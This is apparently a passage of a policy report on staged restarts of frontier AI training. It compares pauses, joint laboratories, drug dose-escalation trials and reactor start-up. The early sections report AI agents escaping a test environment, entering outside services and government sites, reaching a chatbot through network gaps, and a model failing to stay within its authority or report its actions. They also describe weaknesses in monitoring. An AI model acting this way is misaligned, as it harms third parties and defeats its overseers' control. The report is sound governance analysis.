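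Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. In August, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and gave safety research priority in moving to more secure systems. Customer products continued throughout. This is a good precedent for a fallback rule when a model fails a gate, because a halt that also stopped safety research would make the problem harder to fix.

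The condition for restarting the largest run was much vaguer. On 18 August OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment first, but its announcement did not specify how much. It restarted the run ten days later, although Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that it was still holding back some smaller experiments. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Under a gated restart, the authority would have wanted to see that assessment before allowing the largest run to begin.

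The agent in the 20 September run reached a public chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, the detection worked but the response was slow. An authority could avoid some of that delay by requiring an automatic stop.

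OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Once that assumption failed, OpenAI could no longer safely rely on it in other runs, so it was right to stop more than the run where the problem appeared. IANS reports that OpenAI promised not to resume until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

Accounts of the timing differ. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) says OpenAI decided on the wider pause hours after a disclosure on 25 September that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The Tribune reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That figure fits if the pause is counted from the date OpenAI stopped the first run. If the wider pause began on 25 September, it lasted only about six days.

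When OpenAI resumed training, it went further than repairing the original gap by keeping its frontier models off the live internet and letting them practise on stored web pages. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company called this "the responsible approach" given the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. OpenAI's own tests had also found ways for agents to escape, which it then fixed. According to The Tribune, OpenAI concluded that the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That doesn't rule out a harder route, and an outside authority might have demanded more.

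METR and Redwood Research published their findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, three weeks after the restart. But The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked between 21 July and 11 August and assessed the system as it stood by 21 July. Their review therefore can't show whether the safeguards of 1 October were adequate. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive details. At a gate, the authority would need the full report before the restart.

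OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model in the September incident. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra had improved in some areas but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting what it did, according to Mint. She described a trade-off between making a model persist with difficult tasks and making it respect limits.

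OpenAI restricted the model but not its training programme. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company is investigating the cause of the problems and hopes to use the same base model for future GPT-6 models. Reusing the base may be quite safe if the investigation traces the problems to the later stages of training, but OpenAI will judge that for itself. Its rules also allow a successor built on the same base to enter testing as a new model, whereas a gated restart would treat that successor as a retry.

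Unlike the other delays, Anthropic's came before anything had gone wrong. The company postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, mainly to protect its weights better and improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

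Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. This wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for a law.

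WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The restart therefore depends on results as well as the date, as it would at a gate. But counts of staff moved and flaws fixed measure effort, and they do not establish how hard the weights are to steal or how well the next model will behave. Anthropic has not announced a score or an outside test that would settle either question.

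It is also hard for outsiders to tell how much work has stopped. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training one generation of models and moved its chips to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception on that scale. Records of total chip use would not settle this, because the chips would be busy in either case. Inspectors would have to see what each large job was for.

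## Should one supervised project go first, or several countries at once?

Whoever raises the compute cap has to decide who may use the increase, and there are three main options. A joint international project could be the only one allowed to train at the new size. Several countries' national projects could all move up together. Or one project could do a single supervised pilot run at the new cap, and others could follow to the same level after reviewers had examined the result. Inspectors would have less to check if only one project could train above the old cap.

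Suppose the cap is about to rise from 10^27 to 4x10^27 FLOP. With a joint project, only that project trains at the new cap, and everyone else stays at 10^27. If national projects move together, five countries might start runs on the same day. With a pilot, one country hosts the first run and the other four wait. In the earlier example, training took three months and the dwell time was seven months, so the four could start in month 10 and have their own models in month 13, ten months after the pilot's host.

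### Proposals for a joint laboratory

The most detailed proposal for a joint project is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Countries would create MAGIC by treaty, and only MAGIC could train models above a set amount of compute. Member states would make cloud providers block other runs above that limit and would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion the project, with membership open to every country, but they don't explain how members would vote.

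MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as the best existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would slowly build more capable models only after that, and if it couldn't prove they were safe, it would stop and wait for new research. This resembles a stepwise restart inside one laboratory, but the plan doesn't specify the size of each step. Proof is also a much higher standard than the evidence required at an ordinary gate. Miotti (2023) acknowledges in *Taking control* that experts do not know how to show that such systems are safe, so MAGIC might wait a long time before its first increase.

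Member states would share the benefits. At first these would be scientific results, such as medical breakthroughs, which cost almost nothing to pass on. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the economic gains. Access to the AI research would be much more limited. Scientists would work in separate groups on computers isolated from the internet, and anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison. Even member countries would receive research only after MAGIC had vetted it, because a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest models much more powerful.

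*A Narrow Path* proposes its own joint laboratory, GUARD, for the phase in which countries build stable international institutions. GUARD would work on alignment, but the plan's summary has no rules on who would govern it, share its benefits or use its models. A reader's comment on the plan suggested that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions, as companies do, which might win over the industry. Those sales would also give GUARD a commercial reason to release models sooner, and a joint project should be free of that pressure.

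*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the review in which Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose their conditional treaty, also describes Bilge's treaty. Its Joint AI Safety Laboratory would research alignment and develop models above the treaty's lower compute threshold. Unlike MAGIC, the laboratory would have a fixed limit, because nobody could train above the treaty's higher threshold until adequate safety and control methods existed. That threshold is only slightly above GPT-4's training compute, so the laboratory would work at sizes that developers already know well.

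In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. The partners would start with a pilot project, use what they learned to scale up gradually, then bring in the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Lessons from the pilot would therefore guide investment in one large project, rather than determine whether rivals could train at the same size. In the 2025 version of the paper, the United States gets the greatest access to the models and the largest benefits. Belfield compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter, a US-led warplane programme that gives allies more limited access.

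### How the risk adds up

Suppose that each run at the new cap has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. If five countries each carry out one run and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9%

Over the five 4x steps from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP, a joint project that made one run at each step would face the same 4.9% risk, while five countries would make 25 runs and face a risk of about 22%. At any one step, the joint project is safer unless putting everything in one place makes its run about five times as risky as a single country's run.

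Real runs would not be independent, because developers copy one another's methods. If half of each run's risk came from a flaw that all five projects shared, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 3%. If all of the risk came from a shared flaw, five runs would be no more likely to cause a disaster than one. But a shared flaw would affect every project at once, so no country would have a sound model or working safeguards to help deal with the failure.

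| Who trains at the new cap | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| One joint project | 1.0% |
| Five projects at once, with independent risks | 4.9% |
| Five projects at once, with half of the risk shared | 3.0% |
| A pilot, then four others that learn nothing from it | 4.9% |
| A pilot, then four others that cut their own risk by three-quarters | 2.0% |

The last two rows also assume independent risks. They show that going one at a time doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. It helps only if reviewers find something in the pilot that the followers can fix, or that persuades the authority to stop them. Any failure in the pilot also has to be one that people survive. Some drug trials dose one volunteer first for a similar reason, but a bad reaction harms only that volunteer, while a pilot run could harm people everywhere.

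### What independent replication adds

Extra runs have a benefit that the table leaves out. If only one laboratory trains at the new size and reports that its model is safe, outsiders can't tell how much the result depends on that laboratory's methods or on a mistake in its tests.

A second team can check for testing mistakes without training another large model. In the earlier example, a test caught 80% of dangerous models. If a team from another country examined the same model with an equally good test whose errors were unrelated to the first test's, the two teams together would miss only 4% of dangerous models instead of 20%. Countries can therefore get much of the value of replication without any extra training risk, as long as the host gives foreign testers proper access.

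Testing whether a result depends on one developer's data and methods requires a second run. Two teams could do some of this testing at the old cap by training 10^27 FLOP models with different methods before anyone trains at 4x10^27 FLOP, but they would miss problems that appear only at the new size.

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single group. They would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, although this would make security and control harder. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep some of that variety within one project by giving each approach to safety its own team.

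Countries that follow a pilot can copy its methods exactly or use their own. Copying is safer in one respect, because it repeats a run that reviewers have already examined. But the host would have to reveal its most valuable methods, which could also make smaller, unmonitored runs more effective. A country that uses its own methods is running a new experiment at the same size, and the authority should review it almost as closely as the first.

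### Is an exemption for a joint laboratory coherent?

Critics of MAGIC object that a cap exists because nobody knows how to build very capable AI safely, and an international laboratory doesn't know any more than OpenAI or an army does. They argue that if the cap is low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, countries will want to exceed it in their own projects, and if it is high enough that nobody can be sure, a joint laboratory shouldn't exceed it either. They also think people could accept a rule that bars everyone from passing a dangerous point, but not one that exempts a favoured group.

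Supporters of an exemption can reply that the danger of a training run depends on how people carry it out as well as on its size. A laboratory with no competitors could spend longer on testing and keep its models away from the internet. Hausenloy and colleagues also want constant supervision during training, with the means to abort a run, because a model may improve quickly before anyone tests the finished version.

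This reply works only for some levels of danger. Suppose people will accept at most a 0.1% chance of disaster from a run, and joint supervision cuts the risk tenfold. If a company's run at some size would carry a 0.5% risk, the joint laboratory's would carry 0.05%, so the exemption makes sense. If the company's risk would be 20%, the laboratory's would still be 2%, and nobody should train at that size. The exemption makes sense only where the company's risk would be between 0.1% and 1%. A joint laboratory therefore needs its own ceiling, as in Bilge's plan.

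Nobody has measured how far supervision would reduce the risk. It would probably help a good deal against theft, misuse and careless haste, but much less against a model that could deceive or overpower its supervisors. Even without commercial rivals, the project could still face pressure to hurry, because member governments might want the benefits quickly or suspect that another country had a secret project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the conditions under which a secure project could safely continue during a global moratorium as an open research question.

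Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, argued in the online magazine Persuasion (*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, 2026) that an international ban on developing superintelligence is the only solution because no technical one is in sight. A joint laboratory could still work on systems below that level, but his argument is hard to reconcile with a laboratory that keeps making its models more capable.

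A pilot run avoids part of the objection because it gives nobody a permanent exemption. The authority only has to claim that it is better to learn from one run before allowing five, not that one laboratory is uniquely trustworthy. But the pilot itself would be too dangerous if no laboratory could safely do a run of the new size.

### Power and theft

A joint project would give one institution control of the world's most capable models. In Miotti's *Taking control*, MAGIC would also set the limit for everyone else, certify national regulators and maintain a system for shutting down AI in an emergency. It could therefore decide whether its own model was safe and whether anyone else could compete with it. A separate body should control the gates, just as an outsider should approve a company's training runs.

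Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless project run by the US government could do more damage to national security than the status quo. She proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models, emergency pauses that technical staff could trigger, a response plan in case insiders tried to seize power, and protection for staff who report dangers. MAGIC's strict secrecy rules could discourage such reports, so its members would need to let staff take concerns to an independent inspector without risking prison.

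Guarding one site is easier than guarding five. If each of five sites had a 2% chance of losing its model's weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 9.6%. But if there were only one site, the world's intelligence services would concentrate on it, and each additional country that sent staff would create more ways to get in. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that participants in a joint safety project could copy a model's weights, clone the model from its outputs or learn how to reproduce it. It suggests restricting membership and improving information security.

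Hausenloy and colleagues would similarly let many countries join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most advanced research. This would protect the weights, but the excluded countries would have to trust a laboratory they could not see into.

### The countries that have to wait

Governments already have reason to fear depending on somebody else's AI. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) recounts that on 2 June 2026 Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, which offered a model with frontier cybersecurity abilities, to European organisations for the first time. Europe then lost its access. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that a group of "bridge powers" could jointly build frontier models, and need to do so to protect their sovereignty and security. If such countries don't trust the pilot's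 host to share, they may insist on a run of their own.

In the running example, the pilot's host would have its model ten months before anyone else, almost as long as the year that the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up with the United States. The authority could reduce this advantage by allowing the model to be used only for testing and observation during the review, with staff from every participating country. It could also give each pilot to a different host.

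If the next pilot started in month 10, while the other countries were still training at the current size, one project would always be a step ahead. The authority could instead wait until those countries had trained and tested their models, but this would lengthen the time between steps from ten months to twenty.

Waiting countries must also trust the others to obey the rules. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators being adequately independent of political decisions. Critics examining the plan from a Chinese perspective doubt that this is realistic in China, where central government, local government and companies all put pressure on regulators. During a clean-air campaign that began in 2013, for example, local authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air-quality monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its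 own inspectors.

China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent. Its regulators work within ministries led by the Communist Party, but the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections under a treaty. An AI agreement could likewise depend on technically competent regulators and foreign inspectors rather than political independence. Inspectors should have the same access in the United States, where regulators can also come under political pressure.

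Inspections can reveal that a country is breaking the agreement, but they can't stop it from leaving. Miotti would offer technical expertise to countries that join MAGIC and restrict exports of advanced chips to those that refuse. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let only member countries carry out supervised AI work or own chips that could lead to superintelligence.

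These threats will deter China less as it learns to make its own advanced chips, because it will then lose less by leaving the agreement. The United States, which already leads in AI, may also decide it would gain more by going ahead alone. The benefits of staying therefore have to grow over time, perhaps through a larger role in the joint project or earlier use of models that have passed their tests.

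Countries that wait during a pilot can expect to train at the same size later. This is an advantage over MAGIC, which would keep national projects below the cap indefinitely. But if the host used its pilot model for military or commercial purposes while the authority refused to let the others train at that size, the waiting countries would have good reason to start their own runs.

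## What do dose-escalation trials teach?

Drug researchers face a problem much like the authority's. They have to raise the dose of a new drug without knowing how much is dangerous, and can ultimately find out only by giving it to people. In a first-in-human trial, a few people take a low dose, doctors check the results, and another group then takes a higher dose. *Certified Safe* borrows from the law on approving drugs for sale, but a stepwise restart is closer to these earlier trials, although any lessons they offer for a restart rest on analogy.

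### Doses, groups and stopping rules

The starting dose usually comes from animal tests. Researchers find the highest dose that caused no observed harm in a suitable species, estimate the human dose that would produce the same exposure, and reduce it by a safety factor. They also estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) advises normally starting healthy volunteers below the dose at which the drug becomes active.

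Researchers must also state in advance the largest increase between groups, the number of groups and the highest exposure. The agency wants smaller increases if harm rises steeply with the dose, if the estimates are uncertain, or if doctors might not notice a reaction before it became irreversible. *Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of DNDI‐6148, a novel agent for leishmaniasis* describes a trial that used smaller percentage increases at higher doses. Each group had eight healthy men, six on the drug and two on a placebo. The dose doubled four times, from 10 mg to 160 mg, and then rose to 220, 300 and 380 mg, increases of 27% to 38%.

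In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing should stop if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe reactions that do not meet the formal definition of "serious". If a group's results rule out a higher dose, the researchers may try a lower or intermediate dose but are not allowed to repeat the same one.

### The 3+3 design

Cancer trials accept more danger, because the patients are often very ill and have run out of standard treatments. Researchers look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose at which the risk of unacceptable side effects stays within a set limit. According to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, that limit is usually around 20% to 33%. The commonest method is the 3+3 design, in which three patients take a dose and the next move depends on how many have a serious side effect:

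- If none do, the next three patients take the next dose up.
- If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of these three has one.
- If two or more do, at any point, the researchers stop raising the dose. The dose below usually becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

Suppose each patient independently has a chance p of a serious side effect. The trial can move up in two ways. Either all of the first three patients are fine, which has a chance of (1 − p)^3, or exactly one of them has a side effect and the next three are fine, which has a chance of 3p(1 − p)^2 × (1 − p)^3. Adding these gives:

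chance of moving up = (1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^5

If p is 0.3, this is 0.343 + 0.151, or about 49%.

| Patients the dose seriously harms | Chance that the trial moves to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

So researchers have about a 50% chance of going beyond a dose that seriously harms almost a third of patients. The design works tolerably well because each higher dose gets its own test. If three successive doses seriously harm 10%, 20% and 30% of patients, the chance that a trial goes past all three is about 32%. But six patients are too few to reliably reveal a rare danger, so a dose that seriously harms one person in a hundred will almost always pass.

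### Shrinking steps and model-based designs

Many cancer trials raise the dose by a "modified Fibonacci" scheme. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* gives the increases as 100%, 67%, 50%, 40% and then 33% for every later step. A trial starting at 10 mg would then move to doses of about 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93 mg. Large early steps mean fewer patients take doses too low to help them, and smaller later steps limit how far the trial can overshoot a safe dose.

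In practice, the term "modified Fibonacci" covers many different schemes. In *A phase I clinical trial of dose escalation of lobaplatin*, it meant adding the same 5 mg/m² each time. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, reviewed 81 trials that claimed to use such a scheme and found that the ratio of one dose to the previous one ranged from 0.80 to 2.08. They recommend dropping the term. An AI schedule that specified shrinking steps without giving the multiples would be just as open to interpretation.

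The scheme also shrinks the steps based only on how many the trial has already taken, whatever the results. The continual reassessment method uses the results to choose each dose. In a simple version, researchers guess the rate of serious side effects at each dose and assume that the true rate is the guess raised to some power, a. Suppose they guess 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% for four doses. If a is 1, the guesses are correct. If serious side effects at the second dose lower the estimate of a to 0.5, the estimated rates become 22%, 32%, 45% and 55%. Results at the second dose have changed the forecast for the fourth, which nobody has taken. The next patients get the dose with an estimated rate closest to the target, which for a target of 30% is now the second dose.

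The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) needs less calculation because it combines all the results so far at the current dose. With a 30% target and the usual settings, researchers raise the dose if at most about 24% of patients at that dose had a serious side effect, lower it if at least 36% did, and otherwise keep it the same. If two of six patients (33%) had serious side effects, a 3+3 trial would stop escalating, but a BOIN trial would give more patients the same dose.

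*Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) reports that computer simulations consistently favour the newer designs. It also examines 84 real first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs. The median number of dose levels tried was six in trials using the 3+3 design and ten in those using a modified continual reassessment method. Trying more levels allows a finer search, but it doesn't show that the chosen dose was right, because the true rate of side effects is known only in simulations, where researchers set it.

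An authority that extrapolates test scores from models at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP does something similar to continual reassessment, but with far fewer results. It would also find it harder to defend refusing the next increase because of the assumed shape of a curve than because of a fixed rule like 3+3. That rule is crude, but anyone can check whether researchers have followed it.

### London, 2006

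TGN1412 was an antibody that strongly stimulated the immune system. On 13 March 2006, the contractor Parexel gave it to six healthy men in London on behalf of its developer, TeGenero. Each man received about 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the infusions began an average of 12 minutes apart, the first at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00. Symptoms started one to two hours after the infusions, and by midnight all six men were in intensive care. They survived, some with permanent injuries.

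The danger was a massive release of cytokines, the immune system's signalling molecules. TeGenero had considered this and told the ethics committee the risk was low. Neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the short gaps between infusions. If staff had waited three hours after the first infusion, they would probably have seen the reaction in one man and spared the other five.

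*TGN1412* notes that low-level cytokine release in the primate studies should have prompted more caution. The case for gates rests on the assumption that a weaker form of the danger will appear first. It did here, but people gave it too little weight. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* describes how the drug later returned to trials at a much lower dose, with a laboratory test that measured more accurately how human cells respond.

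A British expert group recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). The European Medicines Agency issued the first version of its guideline in 2007. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* reports that the earlier rules focused on choosing a safe starting dose and the doses that followed in trials where each person took the drug once.

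### Rennes, 2016

The next disaster came in a repeated-dose trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial that blocks an enzyme affecting pain and mood. The contractor Biotrial tested it on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France. Two government inspectors reconstructed the trial in an interim report, *Note d'étape* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016).

In the first part, volunteers took single doses, which rose from 0.25 mg to 100 mg. In a later part, volunteers took the drug daily for ten days, and the daily dose doubled from group to group, from 2.5 mg up to 20 mg. The last increase in each part was 2.5x, after a series of doublings, so the steps grew at the top of the range. By the inspectors' count, 84 people had taken the drug by the end of 2015, and the French regulator had heard of no serious reaction.

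On 6 January 2016, a new group started on 50 mg a day. On the evening of 10 January, the fifth day, one man went to hospital. The next morning, Biotrial's staff gave the other seven members of his group their sixth dose without first asking the hospital how he was. Two of the seven were taking a placebo. The companies stopped the trial that afternoon. The man later died, and four others developed serious neurological problems. Biotrial did not formally notify the regulator until 14 January.

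Staff told the inspectors that they had expected the man to come back, and that nobody had asked whether to continue. Biotrial's many written procedures did not cover the situation. In groups where only six people took the drug, the trial's protocol ruled out a higher dose if at least four people had serious reactions of the same kind. It had no rule for when to suspend dosing after a serious reaction. The inspectors still found that the protocol as a whole complied with the regulations and with normal practice.

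ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) found that animal data had predicted that 10 to 40 mg would completely block the enzyme, but about 5 mg almost did so in the volunteers. The 50 mg group was therefore taking ten times that amount every day, with little further effect on the enzyme. The drug was also much less specific to its target than some rival compounds, so it might have acted on other enzymes. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that the committee's experts thought the drug had probably built up in the brain, which would explain why single doses of 100 mg had done no apparent harm.

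The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in 2017 to cover trials of repeated doses. It now expects one volunteer in every group to take the drug before the others, unless the researchers can justify an exception. Researchers must set unambiguous stopping rules and tell participants about serious new reactions before the next dose. When choosing the highest exposure, they should consider the point at which the drug has fully blocked its target and a larger dose would bring no further benefit.

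*Randomised controlled phase I trial of a SARS‐CoV‐2 monoclonal antibody* describes a recent trial of a COVID-19 antibody in which two people in each group of eight were dosed first, one with the drug and one with a placebo.

### What an AI schedule could borrow

Both disasters support setting the rules before anyone has a stake in the outcome. When the situation was unclear early on a Monday morning, Biotrial's staff followed the timetable. If the rules had required an automatic stop after one serious event, staff would have needed a reason to continue. In an AI schedule, a serious incident at the new size should likewise suspend further training at that size until reviewers have investigated it, even if the developer thinks the cause lies elsewhere.

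The European guideline also lets researchers build in the option of a longer review, but requires formal approval to shorten one. An authority could apply the same rule to the dwell time, and could also copy the ban on repeating a failed dose. If a model at 4x10^27 FLOP fails after one at 10^27 has passed, the next attempt would be at an intermediate size, such as 2x10^27. This is stricter than allowing several attempts at the same size, and it would give testers a result from the range between the two sizes, where the problem first appeared.

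The Rennes trial is a good reason to shrink the steps as the danger gets closer, which the limit on AI step sizes also requires. But even doubling the dose to 40 mg might have been too much. The researchers had evidence from the volunteers' enzyme levels that the drug was far more potent than predicted. A forecast that wrong is a reason to stop and reconsider the whole series. The same reasoning supports pausing compute increases when an AI model does much better than forecast.

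Staggered dosing applies most directly to releasing a model to users. A developer could give a new model to 100 people, then to 10,000, and only then to everyone, with a review before each expansion. Each wait has to be at least as long as harm takes to appear. A three-hour wait would probably have protected most of the men in London, but in Rennes the wait after the first volunteer would have had to be at least five days. Some AI incidents in 2026 took months to be discovered, so waits of a few days between groups of users would achieve little unless someone was searching the records.

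### Where the comparison fails

A dose-escalation trial gives the same dose to several people because people react differently to it. An AI gate usually has only one new model to examine, and repeating a test on that model can't replace adding patients because any hidden flaw will be present every time. Suppose 30% of the models that developers might train at a new size would be dangerous. Even a perfect test would pass the first model 70% of the time, and other developers would then start training at the same size. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 safe models in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are dangerous.

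The drug also stays the same as the dose rises. The tablets in Rennes contained the same molecule at 50 mg as at 20 mg, whereas a larger AI model is a new system, often trained with new methods.

Cancer researchers find the maximum tolerated dose by going past it, and in a 3+3 trial they usually stop only after at least two patients have had serious side effects. That can be acceptable because the patients have agreed to the risk, may benefit from the drug, and are the only people it harms. A model that escaped its developer's control could harm people who hadn't agreed to the risk, and the developer would have no equivalent to doctors' main remedy, which is to withhold the next dose.

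Trials in healthy volunteers are a better guide for AI. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to seek the maximum tolerated dose in these trials, and researchers need fresh approval to exceed the exposure limit they set in advance. A restart could similarly set a final compute cap at the outset, perhaps well below 10^30 FLOP, that the authority could not raise through the ordinary gates.

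A drug also acts the same way whether or not it is being tested, so a good result at one dose is reliable evidence about that dose, unlike a good result from a model that detects the test. Even so, months of good results in the Rennes trial did not show what the next dose would do.

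## What does bringing a nuclear reactor to full power teach?

Unlike drug researchers, who have to discover a dangerous dose as they go, nuclear engineers calculate a reactor's full power before anyone builds it. Operators then raise the power towards that level in stages, checking at each one that the plant behaves as predicted. The regulators' documents on this process do not cover AI, so any lesson for a compute schedule is an inference.

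### Chicago Pile-1

In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago by stacking graphite blocks, many of them holding uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the size of each generation of neutrons relative to the last. If k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out, but at 1 it sustains itself and the reactor is "critical".

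A reactor gives warning before it gets there. While k is below 1, it multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by:

multiplication = 1 / (1 − k)

This gives 10 when k is 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. As the neutron count rises, its reciprocal (one divided by the count) falls towards zero, and staff can plot it and extend the line to estimate where it will reach zero. If two equal additions of uranium lower the reciprocal from 1.0 to 0.8 and then to 0.6, it should reach zero after three more. Fermi's team took such measurements as the pile grew and predicted that it could go critical at about the 57th layer.

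On 2 December 1942, the physicist George Weil pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. Before each withdrawal, Fermi calculated where the neutron count would level off, and the team checked the count against his prediction. Late in the morning an automatic safety rod dropped into the pile because its trigger level was too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. In the afternoon he predicted that the next withdrawal would make the count climb without levelling off. It did, and he let the reaction run for 28 minutes, at about half a watt, before ordering a shutdown.

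The team also had time to react because just under 1% of the neutrons emerge seconds or longer after the atom splits, which slows a reaction that is only slightly above critical. The neutron count in the pile doubled about every two minutes.

AI testers know of no measurement that falls to zero as a model approaches a dangerous level, and they don't know whether the final part of that approach would be slow. Fermi's routine is still a good example for a gate, because he committed to a numerical prediction before each step. But his team's approval process is not one to copy, since nobody outside the project reviewed the plan to start a reactor in the middle of a city.

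### From fuel loading to low power

Operators of modern reactors follow the same routine with much more documentation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.68, describes a test programme that the commission would accept. Operators have typically allowed at least nine months for tests before fuel loading and three months for the start-up.

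Staff load the fuel in increments, compare the neutron count with predictions and plot its reciprocal, as Fermi's team did. They write down beforehand what would make them stop, such as an unexpected count, a broken detector or lost contact between the loading crew and the control room. A senior operator with no other duties supervises.

For first criticality, staff predict the control rod position at which the reaction will sustain itself. They then approach that point slowly enough that power grows by at most a factor of e every 30 seconds, or about 7.4x per minute. They also set the automatic shutdown to trigger at its lowest level, roughly 5% to 20% of full power.

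Low-power tests follow, normally below 5% of full power. Staff measure how strongly the control rods slow the reaction, and confirm that the other rods could still shut the reactor down if the most powerful one stuck outside the core.

### Climbing in plateaus

Operators next raise the reactor to its rated power, the maximum its licence allows, in a phase called power ascension. They run the main tests at about 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of rated power. As multiples, the steps between these plateaus shrink from 2x to 1.5x to 1.33x.

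When a reactor reaches 50% of full power, for example, staff measure how heat and neutrons are spread through the core, recalibrate their instruments, and check for leaks and unexpected radioactivity. They compare the results with predictions and with written pass marks that allow for measurement error. They also extrapolate how close the fuel would come to overheating, both at the next plateau of 75% and at the higher power that would trigger an automatic shutdown there. Just before raising the power, they reset that trigger to no more than 20% beyond the next plateau. Designated people must approve the results before the power goes any higher.

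The predictions use realistic values instead of the pessimistic ones in the plant's safety analysis. At an AI gate, the authority should likewise ask for a realistic forecast as well as a cautious one. A developer that deliberately forecasts too much capability will rarely be surprised, so its forecasts show little about how well it understands its models.

Some tests provoke faults on purpose. Staff disconnect the plant from the grid, stop the turbine or close the main steam valves, and check that the reactor responds as designed. The guide calls for a sequence in which safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. An AI developer could likewise test its monitoring and emergency stop on small training runs before relying on them in a large one.

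Pauses also give problems outside the reactor time to appear. POWER Magazine's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing* reports that the Tennessee plant went through more than 40 tests, with pauses at 30%, 50% and 75% power. A transformer fire in the switchyard then stopped testing for a month, although the reactor's systems had responded as designed.

The procedure lets an operator accept equipment that missed its predicted performance, as long as the start-up report justifies the decision. Engineers need this freedom because predictions can be wrong in harmless ways, but it can also allow standards to weaken over time.

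### The steam dryers at Quad Cities

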